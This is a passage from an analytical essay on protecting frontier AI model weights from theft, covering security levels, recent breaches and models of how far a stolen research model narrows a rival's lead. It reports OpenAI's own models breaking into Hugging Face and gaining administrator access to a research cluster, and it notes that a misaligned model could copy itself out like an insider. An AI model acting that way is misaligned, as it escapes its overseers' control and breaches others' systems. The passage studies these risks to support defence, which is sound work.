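The draft puts development, training and internal use on such a network. The network contains smaller, stricter zones for machines that handle the weights directly, and these machines run only code the developer has tested and signed. Each zone must fit in one facility. A hardware limit on outgoing data serves as a last defence, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites impossible. They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to justify relaxing the rule.

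The draft's building requirements draw on the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Staff go through five grades of vetting, and even those with the highest clearance work in pairs near the weights. The draft expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help, but leaves the question open.

Another difficulty is that the draft requires AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or gets hold of the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on another processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. A developer has to press chipmakers for these features years before it needs them.

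The draft also covers more than RAND's scale, which considered only the theft of weights. It includes research code and techniques, a model's inputs and outputs, and attempts at sabotage. It notes that a misaligned model could act as a kind of insider and copy itself out, but leaves specific defences against this to later versions.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what a company cannot add quickly, mainly buildings, hardware and a trained security organisation. It also cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, the first automated researcher could exist before anyone has finished the facilities meant to protect it. A laboratory that waited for proof of automation before starting to build would finish even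 later.

### Where developers stand

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart notes that developers do not publicly say which of RAND's levels they have reached. She adds that AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected them to move towards keeping weights only in data centres. A developer that allows weights on these machines does not meet even RAND's list for Level 2. Practice may well have improved since the talk. Security probably differs a good deal between laboratories, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, also finds that it varies.

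Protecting weights against the most capable attackers remains an unsolved problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls it "one of the hardest problems in AI security". It proposes more work on hardware that would enforce weight protection, and warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption of weights for its more capable models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company now encrypts Astra's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during and after training) and has tightened access to them. OpenAI paused work that did not comply until the teams could fix it.

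These are real improvements, but they do not show where OpenAI falls on RAND's scale. Encrypting stored files helps against someone who copies a disk, but much less against someone who can use the system that holds the keys. RAND already expects some encryption at Level 1 and careful management of the keys at Level 2. Protecting the weights while the model is running belongs to Level 4, and OpenAI does not say in its short description whether its encryption extends that far. OpenAI tightened access to its most capable models after finding serious weaknesses in its research systems, although its policy had long promised strict controls for High models.

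### Breaches and thefts so far

OpenAI discovered those weaknesses because its own models exploited them. When the models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not say whether the models could have reached any weights. None of RAND's five classes covers a model stealing weights, though a model working inside a company resembles an insider in some ways.

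Outsiders got into OpenAI that same month. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how their security firm, Hacktron, took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July and used them to reach internal code repositories. Less than 72 hours after the first discovery, they proved their access by submitting a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository, then stopped testing. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

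The intrusion reached code, but rootxharsh and colleagues do not report reaching any weights. A company may well guard its weights more carefully than its staff's everyday accounts. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that techniques for building models are spread across code, documents and people's heads, so code can still be valuable to a rival.

The speed of the intrusion is probably more worrying than what it reached. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to exploit one of the flaws. RAND scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024 and warned that this might change substantially. If AI gives a small team abilities that once required a much larger one, a company could keep every Level 3 measure in place and still stop fewer criminals than that level is meant to stop.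 The same tools help defenders find flaws first, so the net effect is unclear, but RAND's scores are no longer a safe guide to what attackers or defenders can do.

Criminals also broke into Fireworks AI, a company that provides computing and software for running AI models, twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the first breach they took account and billing information, along with secrets that give access to other systems. In the second, they got in through an outside cloud provider, reached development machines, and took datasets and "other AI-related data". Greig does not mention weights, but "other AI-related data" could include them. The victims included customers such as the software company Notion, so a developer that relies on a supplier like this controls only part of its own security.

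None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case up to December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Weights of Meta and Mistral models did leak earlier, but both sets of files circulated online, where anyone could notice them.

A thief who wants a model for research has good reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would alert the victim and give competitors the model too. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and a developer that did discover a theft might prefer not to announce it.

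The silence is therefore more reassuring about some thieves than others. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% suspicion that someone has stolen a leading model. If the likely thief is a criminal who would sell or publish it, the theft might have a 90% chance of becoming public, and hearing nothing should lower the suspicion to about 4%. If the likely thief is a state with only a 10% chance of being exposed, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 28%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible choice would leave a large gap between the two answers. The public record is decent evidence that no one has stolen and released a leading closed model, but almost no evidence about whether a state is already using a stolen one.

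## What a thief needs besides the weights

Google DeepMind had a reservation about costly security for a model that only speeds up research, because a thief who stole the weights would not also get the company's workflows. This is plausible, though Google gives no evidence for it. A company may also use several models together, with one writing experiments and another checking them, and a thief might get only one.

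How much the reservation should count depends on how hard it is to get the missing pieces, which are chips, software, data and know-how.

### Chips

A thief needs chips to run copies of the model and to carry out experiments. Running copies is probably the smaller problem. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. A thief with a hundredth of those chips could still run the equivalent of ten thousand or more.

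A thief without much computing power would struggle to run experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, divided their research computing budgets. The final training runs of released models took 9.6% of the budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on finding out what works, including experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million in the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu examined.

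Running models takes a growing share of the budget. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite this figure but think that spending on running models for research is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

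### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A thief with a stolen model and few chips could generate many research ideas but test few of them. Whether the ideas would still be useful depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour soon stops helping unless computing grows too. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers on a single shift.

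In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and a company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. In their simpler model the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee.

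Whitfill and Wu's other model gave nearly the opposite answer. It counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because bigger models may need bigger experiments. Computing got cheaper, but the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate was -0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

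The data are too limited to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and their staff counts did not separate researchers from other employees. They also had to guess how much computing went to research, and assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper that Whitfill and Wu helped write, Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both, as one inexpensive way to learn more.

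The research organisation Forethought takes up the same disagreement in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which quotes an objection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch argued that if the inputs are complements, a speed-up from software alone would last only until computing ran short, but it knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are. Forethought has countered that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This does not relieve the shortage in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where a company uses the same improvements to make its largest models more powerful and the experiments have to grow with them.

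Much therefore depends on whether techniques that work in small experiments also work in large models, a question Josephson treats as a crux in a guest essay for Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some advances, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, save more computing as models grow. A thief who is behind has a somewhat easier task, because the experiments only need to indicate what will work in the thief's own next model, which may be smaller than the victim's.

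Some direct evidence suggests that reasoning can replace at least part of experimental work. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much an AI researcher gets out of a given amount of experimental computing. Claude Opus 5.0 got more out of it when it generated more text while reasoning. In one setting, the software did not let the model sit idle until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. A thief could do the same, though the extra reasoning also uses chips.

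### What scarce chips do to the transfer share

Suppose a thief's laboratory has as many researchers as the owner's but a tenth of the chips. The model doubles the research labour at both, and neither gets more chips. Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort is (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where K is computing, L is labour, γ is the importance of computing, σ is the elasticity and r is (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table sets γ to one half, K and L to 1 for the owner, and K to 0.1 and L to 1 for the thief.

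| Elasticity | Owner's gain in research effort | Thief's gain | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | about 14% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 100% |
| 2.58 | 47% | 78% | about 170% |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, the thief's researchers are already limited by how few experiments they can run, so extra labour hardly helps them. If it is 2.58, labour accounts for most of the research output at the poorly equipped laboratory, and doubling it helps the thief more than it would help the owner. The same shortage of chips could therefore make stolen weights nearly useless for research or unusually valuable, and nobody knows the elasticity well enough to say which.

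A thief's percentage gain from the weights depends on the number of chips per researcher, not the total. A thief with a tenth of the owner's chips and a tenth of its staff would get the same percentage gain as the owner at any elasticity, while still doing far less research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, assumes without estimating it that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a laboratory with a tenth of another's computing moves at about a third of its pace, but a better model multiplies both laboratories' pace by the same factor.

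### Chinese laboratories and chip controls

Chinese AI companies have many skilled researchers but comparatively few chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap per researcher is probably smaller, because the Chinese companies also have fewer staff. But the leaders' budgets are still growing quickly. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

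US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, whose own chipmakers are behind. Chinese laboratories could partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting cloud computing power. Epoch AI considers future controls hard to predict.

If new controls stopped laboratories from renting chips, model weights could become less useful to a thief for research but more tempting to steal. A laboratory that loses access to rented chips can test fewer of the ideas a stolen model produces. But theft also saves it the computing power needed to train a comparable model, which matters more when chips are scarce. Using rented chips would also be risky, because the thief would have to load stolen files onto somebody else's machines.

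Epoch AI thinks the chip gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. It also says companies with more chips could pull further ahead by running more AI researchers. A thief with the same weights but fewer chips could therefore still fall behind.

### Software, tools and data

A thief also needs software to load the weights onto chips and run the model. Free programs such as vLLM do this for many open-weight models, and a competent team could probably adapt one once it had worked out the stolen model's architecture. Matching the owner's running costs would be harder. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips, so a thief with Nvidia chips might have to rewrite a lot of software to run a Google model efficiently.

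Developers could in principle design a model to depend on particular hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list such models among the ways to limit the damage from leaked weights. They rate the idea's technological readiness as low, a grade they give to measures that lack a working prototype.

A research model also needs tools that let it open files, launch experiments and read the results. *TasteVal* changed such tools to keep Claude thinking between experiments, and a programmer who had read about the change could probably reproduce it in a day. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents to the public, so a thief can study roughly what good tools do. The stolen model can also write much of the missing software. I think this is the biggest weakness in Google's argument, because a model that programs well enough to speed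 up AI research should be good at building the tools a thief lacks.

Internal data is harder to replace. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. A developer can train a model on its own code, past experiments and researchers' corrections. The thief gets what the model learned from this data, but some of it may be of little use with a different codebase. A rival laboratory could retrain the model on its own records, but a group that has never run large experiments would have none to use.

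People also have to learn which tasks to give a model and how to catch its mistakes. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in six months suggests that a well-run laboratory can change its habits within months. A thief would probably take longer because they would have no access to the people who built the model.

### Algorithmic insights

Finally, a thief needs to know how to build the next model. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights covers techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including ways to train models, refine them after training and run them efficiently. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

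A thief can use stolen weights immediately but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen insight. An insight can improve every later model, though, so RAND considers some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Weights also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but they are much less likely to reveal which ideas failed. Knowing about those failures could save a thief many expensive experiments. Denain and Wu similarly say that competitors who learn what works from the leaders can repeat it for a fraction of the cost. MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's spending is not.

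RAND consulted twenty experts, identified 44 ways to steal insights and defined five insight security levels. Each level is meant to stop the same class of attacker as the weight security level with the same number. An organisation needs suitable weight security first, then adds the insight measures to it.

| Insight level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices and networks |
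| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it; encrypted communications; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal classification of secrets; separate compartments with their own access lists; a ban on personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| 4 | Networks cut off from the internet; encryption that separates compartments; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
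| 5 | Isolated buildings; security-cleared staff who each work in only one top compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to interfere with work, and Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and might require government help. RAND expects security at those two levels to hurt productivity more when it protects insights than when it protects weights, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which the compartments are meant to prevent.

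Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are so spread out and can be very small. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a two-terabyte file for weeks, but it won't slow the theft of an idea that fits in a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an insight as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. They worried most about human sources, including staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference. They also thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as exploiting former employees.

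This further weakens Google's reservation, which applies best to a thief who takes only the weights. Much of what such a thief would lack is easier to steal than the weights. The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI reached internal code but did not report any access to weights. An intruder skilled enough to take the weights could probably take a lot of code and documentation too.

### Who could gain much

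A leading rival laboratory already has nearly everything else it needs, including chips, serving software, records to retrain on and researchers who work with similar models. It could probably put a stolen model to use within weeks, and its transfer share might be close to 100%. The need for secrecy is the main reason to expect a lower share. If thousands of employees used the model, somebody would probably recognise or report it, and a company in the United States or Europe would risk prosecution. A small secret team could use it more safely, but most of the company's research would not speed up. The rival would also gain less if its own model were nearly as good.

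Secrecy is easier for a state programme. A government can vet the staff, direct chips from several companies into one project and have its spies collect insights along with the weights. Finding the people would be harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and a new government laboratory would have few of them and no established workflows. Its transfer share could be low for a year or more. A state would probably do better to give the weights to an existing company. A Chinese company would have skilled researchers and working tools but not enough chips, so the result would depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has reliably estimated.

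A small group, such as a criminal gang or a start-up, usually lacks chips, data and experienced researchers. It might run a few copies of the model to help improve an open-weight one, since refining a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one. Three good engineers could even speed up their work by a larger percentage than the owner did, if they had been spending most of their time coding, but they would still be far behind the frontier. Such a group would probably gain more by selling the weights to someone better equipped.

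If someone published the weights, the open-weight community of universities, companies and hobbyists could share the work of building software and tools, and might close much of the workflow gap within weeks. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing is probably outside the leading laboratories, so the community would have enough chips in total, but those chips have many owners and most are already in use, which would make large experiments difficult. Universities, cloud providers and established companies might also refuse to use the stolen weights. The transfer share for the community as a whole would therefore probably be low, with a few well-equipped groups doing much better. Rival laboratories and states could also download the weights without having to steal them.

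## How far a stolen research model narrows the capability gap

A rival with its own chips, researchers and software could put a stolen model to work quickly. How far this narrows the gap with the leader depends on how much better the stolen model is than the rival's own and how much faster the rival's research goes afterwards.

### A better model and faster research

A laboratory that is six months behind the leader and steals the leader's best model has a better model the same day. This immediate gain is the level effect of the theft, and it does not depend on what the model is good at. A model that drafted excellent contracts but was useless for AI research would still save the thief six months of development.

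If the model also helps with AI research, it speeds up the thief's own research. This "rate effect" is zero on the first day and grows as long as the thief progresses faster than it would have without the stolen model.

Only the rate effect is a reason to make security depend on research uplift. The level effect is a reason to protect any model that is well ahead of rivals' models, so a developer worried about it could base security on the size of its lead. Uplift indirectly enlarges the level effect, because a year of faster research gives the leader a larger lead, but the developer can track that lead without estimating uplift.

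How long the thief stays caught up depends on what it can do with the stolen weights. Running the model is enough to catch up at first, but to stay level the thief also has to produce the next model. If it can keep training the stolen model on its own data, it keeps most of what it gained. Otherwise, the stolen model is only a tool, and the thief's next model starts from the point its own work had reached.

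### A simple model of the gap

The following formula puts the two effects together. It is an illustration, not an estimate.

gap after T months = G(1 − b) + T(s − 1)(1 − f)

The gap is measured in months of ordinary progress. G is its starting size, and b is the share of G that the theft permanently closes. The leader's progress multiplier is s, and the transfer share is f. Without the theft, the rival's pace is 1, or one month of ordinary progress per month.

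The first half of the formula is what remains of the starting gap, and the second half is how far the leader pulls away afterwards. The leader gains an extra s − 1 months of progress every month, and the thief gets a fraction f of that extra progress.

Suppose a rival starts six months behind a leader whose research AI has doubled its pace of progress (G = 6, s = 2). After a year without a theft, the gap is 18 months, because the leader has made 24 months of progress and the rival 12. If the rival instead steals the model and gets half of the speed-up (f = 0.5), it moves at 1.5 times its original pace, and the leader pulls away by only 6 months over the year. The gap is then 12 months if the rival cannot build on the stolen model (b = 0) and 6 months if it can (b = 1). If it can, the gap is 12 months smaller than it would have been without the theft, with 6 months coming from the rival's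 faster pace and 6 from building on the stolen model.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of s, with everything else the same.

| Leader's progress multiplier | Gap after a year without theft | With theft, if the thief cannot build on the model | With theft, if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.4 months | 7.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 54 months | 30 months | 24 months |

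At a multiplier of 1.2, faster research saves the thief little more than a month, while the better model can save up to six months. A developer in that position has good reason to guard its weights, but uplift is a very small part of the reason. At a multiplier of 5, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, faster research saves the thief 24 months, while the better model still saves at most six.

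The last row also shows that a theft can help a rival enormously without bringing it any closer to the leader. The thief that builds on the stolen model ends the year 24 months behind, four times its starting gap. It would need a transfer share, f, above 87.5% to finish less than six months behind. The outcome depends more on f when the leader is moving faster, and chip shortages make f the hardest number to estimate.

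These gaps, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace, are larger than the calendar lags people usually quote. "Six months behind" normally means that a company's best model matches what the leader had six months ago. A leader moving at twice the ordinary pace makes 18 months of ordinary progress in nine months, so the gaps of 18, 12 and 6 months in the middle row are calendar lags of nine, six and three months. The calendar lag can shrink while the capability gap grows.

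### Why the advantage fades

The formula treats the stolen model as equally useful all year, but the leader will keep improving its own models. Suppose that after six months the leader builds a model that raises its multiplier from 2 to 3, while the stolen model still gives the thief a multiplier of 1.5. For the rest of the year, the thief gets only a quarter of the leader's speed-up. Even if the thief can build on the stolen model, it ends the year 12 months behind instead of 6.

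Without the stolen model, the thief would have been 24 months behind, so the theft still saves it 12 months. That is now half of the gap instead of two-thirds, because the gap is larger.

The saving is also limited because a rival six months behind would build an equally good model in about six months, and that model would speed up its research too. The formula instead assumes that without the theft the rival would continue at a pace of 1 all year, with no comparable help from AI. The theft brings the speed-up forward by about G months, which limits the rate effect to roughly G(s − 1)f, or three months instead of six in the worked example.

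On that assumption, faster research is worth more to the thief than the whole starting gap only if (s − 1)f is greater than 1. If the transfer share f is one half, the leader's pace s would have to be more than three times the ordinary pace. Below that, the thief gains more from immediately having a better model than from faster research, provided it can build on the model. If it cannot, faster research is its only lasting gain.

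A thief that keeps improving the stolen model stays ahead of where it would have been without the theft, and each new model may speed up its research more than the last. The benefit could therefore last beyond the first six months, particularly once AI does most of the research. Nobody knows how strongly these gains compound, and the published scenarios of theft differ mainly in what they assume about this.

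### Aschenbrenner's stolen researchers

The best-known early scenario comes from *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He was most worried that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. He argued that China could immediately use the weights to automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and that any lead the US had "would vanish".

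This claim is about full research automation. Aschenbrenner thought protecting the weights of 2024 models mattered much less, since stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would do little for China. By the formula, too, a theft changes almost nothing if the model barely speeds up research (s is close to 1) and the thief cannot build on it (b is close to 0).

The lead vanishes only if b and f are both close to 1. Full automation makes this more plausible because the stolen model can build its own successor, but the thief still needs chips. Suppose automation has made the leader 20 times as fast as the ordinary pace, and the thief can build on the stolen model but gets only half of the added speed. After a year, the thief is behind by 114 months of progress at the ordinary pace, which the leader covers in nearly six months. That lag is about the same as before the theft in the earlier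 example. With a transfer share of 95%, it would be a little over two weeks.

The scenario depends heavily on how many chips the thief has. Aschenbrenner did not think China would be short of chips for long. He thought it might build data centres faster than the United States and find it much easier to power a very large cluster. He also thought China might take fewer precautions. That would help it catch up in a way the formula leaves out, because a leader has a lower s while it stops to test its models.

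Aschenbrenner allowed that the United States might still come out narrowly ahead after a theft, but he worried that its lead would shrink from one or two years to one or two months. This claim is weaker and more plausible than saying the lead would vanish, because it does not require the thief to match the leader's pace exactly.

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they kept their techniques secret, and he considered the theft of those techniques the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He estimated that stolen techniques would help China as much as having at least ten times the computing power. By 2026, however, the best Chinese models were only months behind. This may be partly because techniques leaked, as he feared, or because Chinese researchers found many of them independently. In either case, a shorter lead reduces what a thief gains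 by taking a model.

Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports very strong security for a model that can automate AI research, but it gives little reason to strengthen security for less capable models, except to prepare for that point.

### The theft in AI 2027

The theft of an uplift model is central to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might come to exceed human abilities. Most of its authors are from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, in mid-2026.

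In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 than it would be without AI. AI 2027 estimates that China could speed up its own research by "nearly 50%" if it stole the weights. This implies that China would gain almost the full speedup, even though it has far fewer chips. The estimate makes sense only if extra research labour is about as useful to a laboratory with few chips as to one with many, and the available evidence cannot settle whether it is.

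*AI 2027* treats better algorithms as about half of AI progress, and its multipliers apply only to that half. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. Agent-2, the next model, triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which roughly doubles the overall pace. With a rival six months behind, these figures nearly match the worked example above.

Agent-2 speeds up machine learning research. It is nearly as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its judgment about what to study only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain researcher. Every human researcher in effect manages a team of AI systems.

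Before the theft, Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance and has to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for something better. Under the simple formula, with a transfer share of one half, a year's use of Agent-1 would save DeepCent 1.5 months through faster research, and a year's use of Agent-2 would save six. A thief with one attempt thus has a good reason to wait until uplift is large, although security may be stronger by then. Research uplift may therefore be a fair guide to when a capable state will make its serious attempt, which is a decent argument for tying security to uplift. This argument does not depend on the exact size of the rate effect.

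In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. According to the scenario's footnotes, OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's computing power, and many of DeepCent's chips are older and harder to use together. Within about a month, the stolen model helps DeepCent use its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, quadruples the pace of its algorithmic progress in March. The multiplier reaches 10 by June and 25 by August, when DeepCent's is 10. DeepCent has trained the stolen model further but is progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Its gain over normal speed is about 38% of OpenBrain's (9 divided by 24), compared with the nearly 100% that AI 2027 assumes for Agent-1. The 38% doesn't isolate the effect of the theft, because DeepCent is now using an improved Agent-2 and OpenBrain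 is using newer models, but it shows how the advantage from a single theft can fade within months.

### Two months behind

Even so, DeepCent is only two months behind in August 2027, down from six a year earlier. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described China on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) as "well behind" before the theft and a few months behind after it.

The theft has kept DeepCent in the race, but the gap between what the two sides' best models can do has probably grown, even though DeepCent's lag has shortened from six months to two. In 2026, OpenBrain made perhaps seven or eight months of ordinary progress in six months. By June 2027, its overall pace is about five times the ordinary one and still rising, so it makes at least ten months of ordinary progress in the two months before August.

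In the story, the trailing American companies, which have stolen nothing, release models in July 2027 that approach the one OpenBrain had in January. They are about six months behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is two months behind. The four-month difference is a rough estimate of what the stolen weights gave DeepCent, and it is probably too high. Companies release models some time after building them, so the American companies may be closer to OpenBrain than they appear. The Chinese government has also merged the country's best researchers into one project and directed most new chips to it, which may explain part of DeepCent's lead over the American companies.

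DeepCent steals algorithmic secrets as well as weights. Spies pass on these secrets throughout the scenario, and the last spy reveals the design of Agent-3. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. Separate ratings are sensible because OpenBrain could have kept Agent-2's weights secure and still lost much of its lead through stolen secrets.

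OpenBrain prevents a second theft mainly by limiting how fast data can leave its data centres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so copying it out under these limits would take more than three months. The copy would have little value to a rival two months behind, which could have built something comparable by then. A leader's fast progress also makes earlier thefts less useful. However, the limits work only while the rival stays close, and if DeepCent had fallen two years behind, a three-month wait would have been well worth it.

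*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, also has DeepCent steal Agent-2, this time when DeepCent is more than six months behind. It reuses the fictional companies and models of *AI 2027*, so it is not independent evidence that a theft would turn out this way.

### Where the multipliers come from

The size of these effects depends on multipliers that are largely guesses. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), another supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland assign an algorithmic multiplier of 5 to a superhuman coder, which can do the best human programmer's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same for all research tasks, gets 25. The multiplier is 250 for AI systems vastly better than the best researchers and 2,000 for systems vastly better than people at everything.

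The first of these numbers is the most relevant to uplift, since people would still choose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder writes code about 100 times as fast as a company's staff could. In their scenario, algorithmic progress speeds up only fivefold, because the rest of the research, including the wait for experiments, takes about as long as before. If algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress is about three times as fast.

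This makes it harder to justify strong security by uplift alone. At a multiplier of 3 and a transfer share of one half, the limited rate effect only just equals the starting gap. On the paper's figures, then, even a model that had completely automated programming would help a thief about as much by being a better model as by speeding up the thief's research. The rate effect would clearly dominate only if the model also took over the scientists' work, which is close to full automation.

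The figures for the theft's consequences deserve only modest trust, because they are a careful group's best guess rather than the output of a tested model. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. Lifland also told AXRP that the forecasts of how fast progress would accelerate served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The authors finished these forecasts late in the project, when changing the speed of events would have meant rewriting much of the story.

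### What the authors have revised

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts that full automation of coding will arrive three to five years later than the group's earlier model predicted. A significant reason for the change is that the group now expects AI to speed up research less before full automation. If so, a thief would gain less from faster research during the period that uplift thresholds are meant to cover.

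Later evidence moved the forecasters' dates earlier again. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches that milestone when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead estimated in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Uplift had lagged behind most of their other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies about twice as fast, and that the added speed (the multiplier minus 1) was doubling every five months. If that continued, after about 21 months programmers would be 20 times as fast,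 the level at which Kokotajlo places the automated coder.

By the takeoff forecast's reasoning, doubling programming speed might raise the overall multiplier only slightly above 1. METR's later study of Anthropic suggests a larger effect, with AI help multiplying progress by perhaps 1.7 in a year, though its range is wide. Under the simple formula, a thief with a transfer share of one half would gain about four months from faster research over a year at a multiplier of 1.7, compared with about one month at 1.2.

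Even 1.7 may be too high for s, because the formula compares the leader with a rival, and rivals use AI too. If the leader's models multiply its pace by 1.7 and the rival's own models multiply its pace by 1.4, the leader moves only about 1.2 times as fast as the rival. A stolen model would then add much less than the leader's total uplift suggests. This is another reason to expect a threshold like Google's, which is based on a developer's own speed-up, to overstate how much a well-equipped rival could gain from theft.

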